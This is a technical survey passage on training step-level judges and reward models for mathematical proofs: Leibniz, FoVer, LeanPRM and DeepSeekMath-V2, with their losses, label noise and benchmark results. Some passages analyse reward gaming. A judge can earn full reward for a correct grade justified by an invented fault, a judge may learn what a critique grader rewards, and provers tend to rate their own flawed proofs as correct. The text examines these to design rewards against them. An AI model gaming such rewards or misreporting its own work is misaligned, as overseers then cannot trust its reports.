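L_text is the ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the model to write the critique and the JSON. Suppose the expected values are 3.6, 2.0 and 3.0 and the annotators gave 3.8, 1.5 and 3.0. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0, so their mean, L_EVA, is about 0.097 and adds about 0.048 to the total. The error of 0.5 counts about six times as much as the error of 0.2, whereas cross-entropy does not account for how far a predicted score is from the annotators' score.

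The two losses have slightly different optima. For a target of 3.8, the training text contains a 4, so cross-entropy pushes all the probability onto 4, for an expected value of 4.0. If that digit's cross-entropy counted in full, it would outweigh the other loss and the expected value would end up at 4.0. Implementations normally average cross-entropy over the whole sequence, so it has little effect on any single token. In a sequence of 200 tokens, a model that divides its probability between 3 and 4 does best with about 82% on 4, which gives 3.82. The weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't balance the two losses as evenly as it appears to, and its effect depends on how long the critiques are.

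Critiques vary in length, so the scores don't appear at a fixed position. Ji and colleagues search the raw text for the character after `"logic_score":`, use the tokenizer to find which token contains it, and read the logits one position earlier, where the model predicts that token. An error of one position could train the model's prediction of a comma instead of the score. If the search fails for a training example, they omit the squared-error loss where appropriate and keep the ordinary loss.

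Leibniz then uses greedy decoding, so the same input should always produce the same critique and scores. In preliminary runs with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the critique sometimes changed, and the scores changed with it. Even with greedy decoding, the scores rest on only one of many rationales the model could have written. Ji and colleagues mention averaging over several critiques, as GenRM does, but leave it for later because of the extra computation.

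### How well Leibniz scores steps

Leibniz is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 1,800 records. Ji and colleagues tested it on 400 other records, keeping problems separate between the two sets where possible. Many of the bad proposals are fluent mathematics that doesn't help prove the current goal. One tries to prove that n × n > 0 for a natural number n > 0 by applying the Pythagorean theorem. Ji and colleagues intend Leibniz to mark this proposal much lower for fit than for logic, but they don't report the marks it assigned.

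The evaluation compared Leibniz with two models that were prompted but not fine-tuned, and with two other ways of fine-tuning the same small model. "Pairs ranked correctly" is the share of cases in which the judge scored a correct proposal above a flawed one for the same goal state.

| Judge | Squared error, logic | Squared error, fit | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
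| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt only | 1.250 | 1.680 | 0.450 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.842 | 1.154 | 0.612 | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning, marks read from the text | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Value head, no critique | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Leibniz | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

Leibniz ranks pairs best and correlates best with the annotators, while the value head has a slightly lower squared error. The root-mean-square error on logic is about 0.58 points for Leibniz and 0.56 for the value head. The method's main attraction is that it provides a critique with almost no loss of accuracy.

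One judge can have the better correlation and the worse squared error because shifting every score or stretching the scale changes the squared error but not the correlation. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prediction with the smallest possible squared error also has the highest possible correlation, as does any prediction made from it by such a shift or stretch. A judge that gave every step 0.6 points too much would have a perfect correlation of 1 and a squared error of 0.36, about the same as Leibniz's.

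Shifting or stretching the judge's scores doesn't affect GRPO if they are the entire reward, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In that case, the ranking and correlation figures are the relevant ones. If the score is added to Lean's reward of 0 or 1, its scale matters.

The lead of 3.4 percentage points over the value head is less certain than it looks in the table. Even if the test contained 400 separate pairs, the lead would amount to about 14 pairs, and each figure would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Ji and colleagues report no margins of error. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its 72.4% is little evidence of how well current models would do when prompted.

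The comparison with plain fine-tuning mixes two changes. Leibniz trains with an extra loss, and it reads its score from probabilities where the other model's score comes from the text. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, had already combined written reasoning, an expected score from 1 to 5 and a squared-error loss, for judging general text, and they tested the parts separately. With the same training data throughout, the average correlation with the reference scores was:

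- 0.521 with ordinary training and the score read from the text;
- 0.617 with ordinary training and the expected value;
- 0.650 with the squared-error loss and the expected value.

About three quarters of the improvement came from reading the probabilities, which requires no special training. Something similar may be true of Leibniz, but this has not been tested. The test would only require computing expected values for the plainly fine-tuned model.

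*TRACT* also points to a weakness in how Leibniz was trained. Chiang and colleagues first trained their judge on rationales by GPT-4. Given those rationales, it predicted the training scores with a typical error of 0.12 points. When it had to write its own rationales for the same examples, the error rose to 0.63, because it had learned to score from GPT-4's reasoning, which differed from its own. Chiang and colleagues then had this judge write new rationales for the training set, paired them with the original scores, and trained a fresh model on these pairs. Without this second round, the correlation was 0.094 lower. Leibniz probably has the same problem, since it was trained on critiques by human experts but has to score from its own. Ji and colleagues describe no second round.

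A more basic limit is that the annotators' scores are the standard throughout, and those scores don't show whether a highly rated proposal leads to a proof that Lean accepts. Ji and colleagues didn't use Leibniz in a proof search or to train a prover, and they present it as one component that still needs to be tested in those ways.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used an early relative of generative reward models in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They trained a prover for an earlier version of Lean to estimate how much work a goal still needed. The model predicted one of 11 tokens, from "no proof found" to "very short proof", and the prover used the average weighted by their probabilities to choose which goal to work on next. The model wrote no rationale, and its labels came from the prover's own searches. Polu and colleagues preferred this method to a value head because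 it required no change to the model.

The success rate for a single search rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on library theorems that the prover hadn't trained on. The new prover had also trained on additional proofs, so the estimates can't account for all of the gain. With the same change, the rate on the validation half of miniF2F rose only from 28.4% to 28.5%. Polu and colleagues concluded that estimates learned from library theorems carry over poorly to competition problems. Leibniz learned from far fewer examples, and nobody has yet tried it on a different kind of problem.

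## Using a proof checker to label training data

A process reward model learns from labeled steps, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on solutions to math problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). After filtering, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. This dataset, PRM800K, is still a common point of comparison for step judges. Labelers could join the project if they agreed with reference labels at least 75% of the time, so they could disagree with up to a quarter of those labels and still qualify.

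Math-Shepherd avoids human labels by sampling continuations and checking them against a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. Even when a problem has a final answer, reaching it is weak evidence that the steps are correct. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a faulty step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest ones.

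Lean reports where a proof fails, which suggests a cheap way to label steps.

### Labels from the first error

*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) labels each step of Lean code that a model has translated from ordinary language. Steps before the first error Lean reports count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. The paper compares a judge trained on these labels with one trained on data where every step has the same label, based only on whether the whole translation compiled. Both judges predict results that running Lean would give directly. In the final round of training, the translations picked by the judge with step labels compiled 41.1% of the time on basic theorems, against 39.1% for the other judge. Its lead on two other test sets was also about two points.

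Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used formal labels to train judges for ordinary-language reasoning. Their method, FoVer, produced 40,000 labeled steps, half of them wrong. The automatic solver Z3 checked half the steps, which came from logic puzzles, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the other half, which came from formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

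FoVer checks each step in isolation. Suppose a step claims that C follows from B and "A implies B". FoVer uses Z3 to check whether B, "A implies B" and "not C" can all be true together. They can, so the step is wrong. Isabelle stops at the first error, so FoVer replaces every other step's proof with `sorry` and runs Isabelle once per step. A sound step after a faulty one therefore counts as correct, whereas Lu and colleagues' rule would label it incorrect. Checking steps in isolation can miss flaws in how they fit together, such as a conclusion that still depends on a temporary assumption. Kamoi and colleagues left arguments that use temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, out of the logic data.

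Training the FoVer judges only on formal steps also made them better at finding errors in prose solutions. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On the ordinary-language solutions in ProcessBench, that rate rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B.

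The judges improved much less at choosing the best of seven solutions. On four math benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama judge and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen judge. Outside mathematics, on two tests of whether one sentence implies another, the Llama judge's average rose from 47.8% to 55.6%, while the Qwen judge's stayed at 58.4%.

Training on formal labels can also make a judge too strict. One solution divided 245 by 45 and wrote 5.44 instead of 5.444…, which was harmless because the problem asked for a whole number. A teacher would not reject that equation, though a proof assistant would. The Llama model scored the step 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after.

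FoVer's judges are also discriminative in practice. The score is the probability of the word "correct", with no reasoning before it.

### How LeanPRM labels prose

FoVer trains a judge on formal code and then uses it on prose. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, closes this gap by having a model write each step twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. The procedure has four parts:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5 for most theorems, receives a theorem and writes a numbered proof in one pass. Each step is a sentence with its own line of Lean. The sentences must read as a complete proof and may not mention Lean or its tactics.
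2. Lean checks the formal lines in order. Because each line belongs to one sentence, an error points to one sentence.
3. A second model call reads Lean's error and decides whether the mathematics failed or only the Lean code.
4. The judge trains on the sentences and their labels, and never sees the Lean lines.

The first model gets no feedback from Lean because the researchers want its mistakes, and with feedback it would repair them or give up. The researchers also never ask for a wrong proof, so the model makes its errors while trying to write a correct one, unlike the errors in deliberately corrupted proofs.

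One training example concerns the claim that, for every exponent k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. The attempt goes as follows, with the sentences shortened:

| Step | Sentence | Lean line | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix an arbitrary bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2 | As a first attempt, take n = 1. | `use 1` | correct |
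| 3 | It remains to show that 1 exceeds N and that 1 divides the sum. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4 | The first claim need not hold in general, but try to get it by direct evaluation. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

The attempt can't succeed after step 2, because 1 can't exceed every N. Lean still accepts `use 1`, just as it accepted `generalize 3 = x` in the earlier example. Step 5 is true, but it is labeled "incorrect" because it comes after Lean's first error. First-error labels therefore show how far Lean got before an error, not which step ruined the proof or which steps are false.

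Another problem with step 4 is that its full text describes the sentence as "the weak point of this attempted construction". The researchers remove incorrect proofs whose failing step contains phrases that reveal the error, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow", but this sentence passed the filter. A judge could learn to look for such phrases, which would be of little use on a proof whose author believes it is correct.

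### Separating bad mathematics from bad Lean

A line of Lean can fail even when the informal proof step it formalizes is correct. For example, one attempt tries to prove that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. Its third step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line cites the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept. A rule that labels every step from the first Lean error onward as incorrect would mislabel that step and the two after it, although the informal proof is correct.

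The second model call is supposed to catch such cases. The model discards an attempt if the sentences and the Lean code describe different mathematics. If the only fault is syntax, such as a missing parenthesis or a renamed lemma with the same content, the model may patch the line once, and the proof stays only if Lean then accepts it. The model may not change a claim, add a fact or swap a tactic.

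For the remaining failures, the model assigns one of ten error classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption, an invalid bound in an inequality or a missing case. The other four concern the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. The model assigned the proof about 2^d − 1 to one of these four because it applied a theorem where the theorem's formal hypotheses don't hold. The researchers dropped every attempt in the four Lean classes, about a third of the failures.

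About 17,800 theorem statements yielded 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, an average of 14 per proof. Every step is correct in 6,370 of the proofs, and the other 4,264 contain an error.

Nearly all the theorems come from two public collections, NuminaMath and Lean-Workbook. About 75% of the proofs for NuminaMath theorems are incorrect, while 94% of those for Lean-Workbook theorems are correct, so a judge could score well just by recognizing the style of the problem. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer kind of proof, correct or incorrect, within each collection until the two kinds were balanced.

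### The reward for labeling steps

The judge is a small open model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters in the main comparison. It reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. GRPO then compares eight such responses to the same proof, using the reward

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · [1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0].

For a proof that contains an error, R_step = R_c · R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps the judge labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. For a fully correct proof, R_step is 1 if the judge labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. A response also earns 0 if it has the wrong format, leaves out the reasoning or gives a verdict that contradicts its own labels.

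If the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect, a judge that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, so R_step = 0.5. Its verdict of "incorrect" is right, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65.

The product penalizes giving every step the same label. Labeling all six steps correct gives R_i = 0 and a wrong verdict, for a reward of 0. Labeling all six incorrect gives R_c = 0, which leaves only the 0.3 for the verdict, and doing the same on a correct proof earns nothing. When a proof fails near its end, as this one does, flagging errors too early earns more than flagging them too late. A judge that starts one step early, at step 4, gets 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 = 0.825, compared with 0.65 for starting one step late.

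The reward does not depend on whether the judge's written reasoning is correct, so a judge that flags the right step for a bad reason still receives the full reward.

### Lean's labels against human labels

To test the labels, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, for 500 updates, on three kinds of data. One judge learned from LeanPRM, one from PRM800K's human labels, and a third model practiced solving math problems without any judging. They tested all three on five benchmarks:

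- LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs that the researchers set aside from their own pipeline, half of them incorrect. A proof counts only if the judge labels every step correctly.
- Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain difficult proofs, the latter for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score averages a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect proofs, so guessing gives 50%.
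- ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions in a different average, the harmonic mean.
- PRMBench measures how often the judge finds the first error.

| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 | 42.5 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 43.3 |
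| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| Four commercial models, prompted | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 80.7–85.4 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 |

The judge trained on LeanPRM beat the one trained on PRM800K's human labels by 14.4 points on LeanPRM-Bench, 9.7 on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench. The last two results matter most because those proofs come from outside the pipeline. The untrained model scored below chance on Hard2Verify, probably because answers in the wrong format count as wrong. Some of the gain over that model may therefore come from better formatting, but this wouldn't explain the lead over the PRM800K judge, which learned the same format.

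Practice at solving raised the third model's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but didn't make it better at judging proofs. In the earlier GenRM experiments, solving practice did improve a judge, but that judge was also trained in judging.

On ProcessBench, the judge trained on human labels scored 83.0, while the LeanPRM judge scored 74.9, barely better than the untrained model. The human labels, which come from PRM800K, have an advantage here because they cover the same kind of short solution. The researchers also point to a difference in convention. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas their labels mark the first unjustified step. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before ProcessBench's first error rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, which they haven't tested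 directly, and resembles the strictness that Kamoi and colleagues saw with 5.44.

It would also fit a less flattering explanation, that the judge had learned from wrong labels to flag sound steps.

The improvement in choosing proofs was small. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems, and each judge picked one proof per problem from a random sample of 16. The LeanPRM judge picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K judge and 32.4% for random choice. Over 30 problems, the LeanPRM judge's lead over random choice amounts to about one more correct pick. The PRM800K judge did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct.

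The selection method may limit how well both judges perform. They only accept or reject each proof, and the program chooses at random among the accepted ones. Averaging verdicts over several rationales, as GenRM does, would let the program rank the proofs.

After training, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.0% on LeanPRM-Bench, barely above the 4-billion model's 74.7%. The 0.6-billion model scored 54.0%. Training changed the 8-billion model's scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench by at most half a point.

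The prompted commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). All four beat the trained 4-billion-parameter judge by at least 14 points on IMO-GradingBench and 8 on Hard2Verify. On LeanPRM-Bench, however, the small judge beat Sonnet 5 and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the small judge matches much stronger models mainly on its own pipeline's benchmark, it may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline as well as how to check proofs.

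### How clean are the labels?

The researchers say that their negative labels mark errors in the mathematics. Their own audits support this only in part.

In the first audit, Claude Opus 5 read proofs without seeing their labels. The proofs came from the pool before the four Lean-related classes were removed. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

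The second audit examined 30 individual flagged steps from each of six classes. Opus 5 judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps sound in each of the four Lean-related classes, so the researchers removed those classes. They kept the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, although Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps sound in each. These two classes account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs.

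About 43% of the 60 audited steps were correct but had been labeled "incorrect" in the judge's training data. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 56%. The researchers believe that most of these false labels occurred when the Lean line for a correct step failed for formal reasons and the second model then misclassified the step. First-error labeling makes each mistake worse, because every later step in the proof is also labeled "incorrect".

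The auditor could be wrong too. It is a single model from the same family as the one that wrote the proofs, and no human checked its answers. The researchers asked it whether a strong grader would accept the step, which is a looser standard than Lean's.

The positive labels are more reliable than the negative ones. If Lean accepts the paired proof, the label can be wrong only if the sentence and the Lean line differ in meaning, or if the proof gets past Lean with a trick such as `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The researchers didn't screen the first model's Lean lines for `sorry`, and they later found it in one training proof labeled "correct". A rejection is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this particular piece of Lean code failed.

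The noise also affects the benchmark, which comes from the same pipeline. If 43 of its 100 incorrect proofs had a sound step marked as the first error, a judge with perfect mathematical judgment would match the labels on about 157 of the 200 proofs, or 78%. The four commercial models scored between 72% and 80%. This is a rough estimate from a small audit, but it suggests that a score in the high seventies may be near the limit of what mathematical skill can achieve on this benchmark.

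In their first runs, all four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 benchmark proofs. A version of the small judge with longer training got 8 of these exactly right. One of the eight is meant to show that among 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 kinds, according to which of the nine possible primes divide them an odd number of times, so two numbers of the same kind multiply to a perfect square.

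The step marked as the first error is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs in which both numbers are of the same kind. The proof given is that while more than 512 numbers remain, two must be of the same kind, so we can set them aside and repeat. This justifies the count, though the researchers say it doesn't. Each round removes two numbers and adds one pair, and the rounds continue until at most 512 numbers are left.

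The gap is in the next step, where the proof counts the square roots of the pairs' products instead of the pairs, although two pairs can have the same product. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected there. The Lean line for the earlier step seems to have counted square roots already, so Lean may have rejected it for a flaw that the corresponding sentence of the proof didn't contain. Grading against the label gave credit to the small judge, which agreed with it, but not to the two models that found the real gap.

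In another of the eight, the proof defines a symbol and then stops before reaching its conclusion. LeanPRM's convention is to label the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect, so the harmless definition is labeled incorrect. The small judge did detect a real flaw here, while all the other models in the comparison accepted the unfinished proof. But it also makes plain mistakes, such as accepting a proof built on a false algebraic identity that all four commercial models detected.

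### Noise in other systems

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a tutoring system with similar noise. The system translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and reports errors in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 proofs and found that the system had wrongly reported an error in 11 of the 56 that were fully correct.

The system looks much better when assessed on individual steps, since it rejected only 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully. But correct steps are far more common than incorrect ones, so even if the system had caught all 95 incorrect steps that it translated faithfully, about 30% of the steps it rejected would have been correct. A judge learns to recognize errors from the rejected steps, so even a low error rate on correct steps can leave many of them among its examples of errors.

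The tutoring system also made the opposite mistake. It translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, often by silently correcting them. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, Lean would reject the statement because the dimensions didn't match. The translating model would then revise the statement until Lean accepted it, removing the student's error. LeanPRM's first model never receives Lean's error messages, so it can't revise its translations in response to them, and the rules for the second model forbid mathematical repairs.

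*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of an ordinary-language solution into a Lean statement and runs a prover on it. It treats a failed check as evidence rather than a label, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Each step gets one of four outcomes: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A small neural network scores the whole solution from the sequence of outcomes, and the system combines this score with that of an ordinary process reward model.

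### What the comparison leaves open

LeanPRM differs from PRM800K in both the source of its labels and the kind of text it contains. PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, while LeanPRM consists of proofs. Much of the gain on other proofs could therefore come from training on proofs, regardless of how the training proofs were labeled.

The missing experiment is to train a judge on the same LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one way to make such labels, by having a model check each solution many times and combining the results, without a proof checker, human or reference answer. The LeanPRM researchers acknowledge that they didn't run such a comparison. Until someone does, the results show that a judge can learn from labels that start with Lean, but not that the gains come from Lean's part in them. Comparing against expert grades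 would also be useful, but would cost much more.

The corpus also covers a limited range of errors, since all of them come from a Claude model, and people or other provers may make different kinds of mistakes.

### What theory adds

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why a judge trained on checker-made labels should work on other kinds of reasoning. They wrote about FoVer, before LeanPRM appeared. Their main result is an upper bound on the judge's average error on new tasks:

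test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2·D·L + √[(KL + ln(4√m / δ)) / (2m)] + 2·C.

- Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong. Confusingly, they call it the "formal verification accuracy".
- D measures how different the training steps are from the test steps, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
- L limits how sharply the judge's score can change between similar steps.
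- m is the number of labeled steps, and KL measures how far training moved the judge from a starting distribution that was fixed before it saw the data.
- C measures how flexible the family of possible judges is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The bound is stated under two assumptions. The first is that the error on any one step lies between 0 and 1. The second is that the checker gives similar steps similar labels, which is doubtful for formal proofs, where swapping `Nat.add_zero` for `Nat.zero_add` can turn a valid proof into an invalid one. The proof of the bound doesn't seem to use the second assumption, but it does rely on an unstated one, that "correct" means the same thing in training and in testing. ProcessBench and LeanPRM define "correct" differently, so the bound doesn't cover ProcessBench, the one benchmark on which LeanPRM's judge lost.

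A bigger problem is D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of steps. The set of steps written in Isabelle code includes every Isabelle step in FoVer's training data and no step of an English solution, and the logic half of the data is just as easy to tell from English. So D is 1, and the upper bound on the error is greater than 1, a bound that any judge meets. The theorem therefore can't explain the transfer from formal code to prose that motivated it. Rahman and Alsharari's experiments use values of D between 0.05 and 0.30.

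The bound may be more informative for LeanPRM, whose judge trains and works on prose, so D can be well below 1. More data can reduce only part of the bound. Rahman and Alsharari's estimate of how many examples a judge needs applies only if the extra error we tolerate is larger than Δ + D + 2·D·L. The LeanPRM researchers expect their method to scale as provers improve, since stronger provers would supply longer and harder proofs. Using a million proofs instead of ten thousand would shrink the terms that depend on m, but Δ would stay the same unless the second model also got better at distinguishing mathematical errors from errors in the Lean code.

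## Training a judge on graded proofs and checking its reasons

Lean supplies the step labels for *LeanPRM*. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge and a prover for ordinary-language proofs without a proof checker. Training began with grades from experts and ended with labels that models produced on their own.

### Learning to grade

The training problems come from Art of Problem Solving, a website that archives mathematics contests. Shao and colleagues took 17,503 of them, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt proofs. That model's proofs tended to be short and full of mistakes, so it revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then graded a random sample:

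- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof that cites a result from a research paper also has to prove that result, or it can't get a 1.

The judge reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds and gives one of the three grades. It learns through GRPO with the reward

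R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the expert's grade and s′ is the judge's. R_format is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a grade that a program can extract, and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 1 to a proof the expert graded 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns nothing.

Under this reward, the middle grade is a safe choice when the judge is uncertain. Suppose that, based on the judge's evidence, a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. Answering 0 or 1 earns an average reward of 0.5, while answering 0.5 earns 0.6. So a grade of 0.5 can mean that the proof has a small gap, or that the judge is uncertain whether it deserves 0 or 1.

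### A right grade for an invented fault

A judge might be given the claim that if n² is even, then n is even, with this proof: "Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k for some k, so n² = 4k², which is even." The proof deserves a 0 because it establishes the converse of the claim. The judge could wrongly object that 4k² might be odd, give the proof a 0 and still receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a second model that grades the critique. Experts first scored a set of the judge's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and whether they justified the grade. The second model learned to predict these scores in the same way that the judge had learned to predict grades. Its output then became a third factor in the judge's reward:

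R_judge = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_critique.

Because the factors multiply, the complaint about 4k² should now earn nothing, even though the grade of 0 is right.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the critique grader measured that quality, and the judge had been trained to score well with it, so part of the rise could come from learning what the grader rewards. A new round of expert scores would have separated that effect from real improvement. The criteria also seem to cover only whether the reported faults are real and sufficient, so a critique that finds one fatal error in a proof with three could still get full marks.

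In a controlled comparison outside mathematics, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two chatbot responses (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*). They split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured what share of those points a judge's reasons covered. Training on the verdict alone reduced coverage from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised the winner without comparing it to the loser rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward was the verdict score multiplied by a score for the reasons, coverage rose to 37%.

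The combined reward also improved the verdicts. A judge with 14 billion parameters averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks with it, compared with 76.8% with the verdict-only reward. On creative writing, with different annotators, the combined reward raised coverage by only about 1.4 points, while verdict-only training lowered it by 7 points. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also grades both a judge's rationale and its choice.

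*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reason. Experts analyzed 888 model-written proofs at university level, and eleven models then judged them. The researchers counted correct rejections first by the verdict alone, then only when the model's reasons also agreed with the experts'. On average, the share of invalid proofs counted as correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower under the second count. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked matching reasons. Some of these may still be good rejections, since a model can find a real flaw that the experts described differently or ranked as minor.

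Kong and colleagues also trained a judge with a reward for its critiques. Their grader compares each critique with an expert's analysis of the proof, which is much easier than deciding whether a reported fault exists. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. This requires an expert analysis for each training proof, and they collected about 2,000. The grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 requires experts during its training, but can then assess critiques of new proofs without them.

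### Paying the prover to admit failure

The judge's grade can serve directly as a reward for the prover. Shao and colleagues also wanted the prover to check its own work. But they found that when it wrote and graded a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

They therefore had the prover follow every proof with a self-assessment in the judge's format, and rewarded both:

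R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_self),

R_self = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_critique.

Here s is the judge's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the prover gave itself, and R_critique is the quality of the self-assessment. With the format correct, the main cases work out as follows:

| Judge's grade | Prover's own grade | Quality of self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
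| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

A correct proof that the prover rates as correct earns the full reward of 1. If the prover submits the even-number proof above, rates it as worthless and explains that it proves the converse, it earns 0.24. If it rates the same proof as correct, it earns 0. A correct proof with a mistaken self-assessment earns 0.76, so finding a correct proof still matters most.

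The prover's own grade doesn't affect the first term, so admitting a flaw never lowers that term. Suppose the proof will get a 1 with probability q and a 0 otherwise. With a sound self-assessment, a self-grade of 1 adds 0.24 · q on average and a self-grade of 0 adds 0.24 · (1 − q), so the prover does better with a 1 whenever q is above one half. This discourages the prover from giving full marks to a proof that is probably wrong, but a prover with a 55% chance of being right still does best by giving itself full marks.

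The reward depends on the judge's grade, whether or not that grade is right, although the prompt warns the prover, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" A prover that reports a fatal flaw the judge has missed loses the 0.24.

### Labels without experts

Training alternated between the two tasks. In each round, Shao and colleagues improved the judge first and then trained the prover, starting from the judge's parameters. As the prover got better, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts completely:

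1. The judge writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the model makes m assessments of whether the fault is real. A majority of these confirms the critique.
3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest grade. If at least k of them are confirmed, that grade becomes the label.
4. If none of the reported faults survives, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to experts or out of the dataset.

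Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and five critiques score a proof 1, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0. If both zeros are confirmed, the label is 0, although most critiques found nothing wrong. If only one is confirmed, the proof gets no automatic label.

The procedure can rely on a minority of critiques because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw, at least one of 16 independent critiques will find it 97% of the time, and at least two will find it 86% of the time.

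But critiques by the same model aren't fully independent. If the judge never notices a flaw, the proof is labeled 1, and the next version of the judge learns to accept that flaw. Mahdavi and colleagues found repeated mistakes of this kind when they used GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven attempts, all with critical errors, and taking a majority over five judgments didn't help. Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels aligned well with expert judgment in quality checks, but give no figure.

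### What the contests tested

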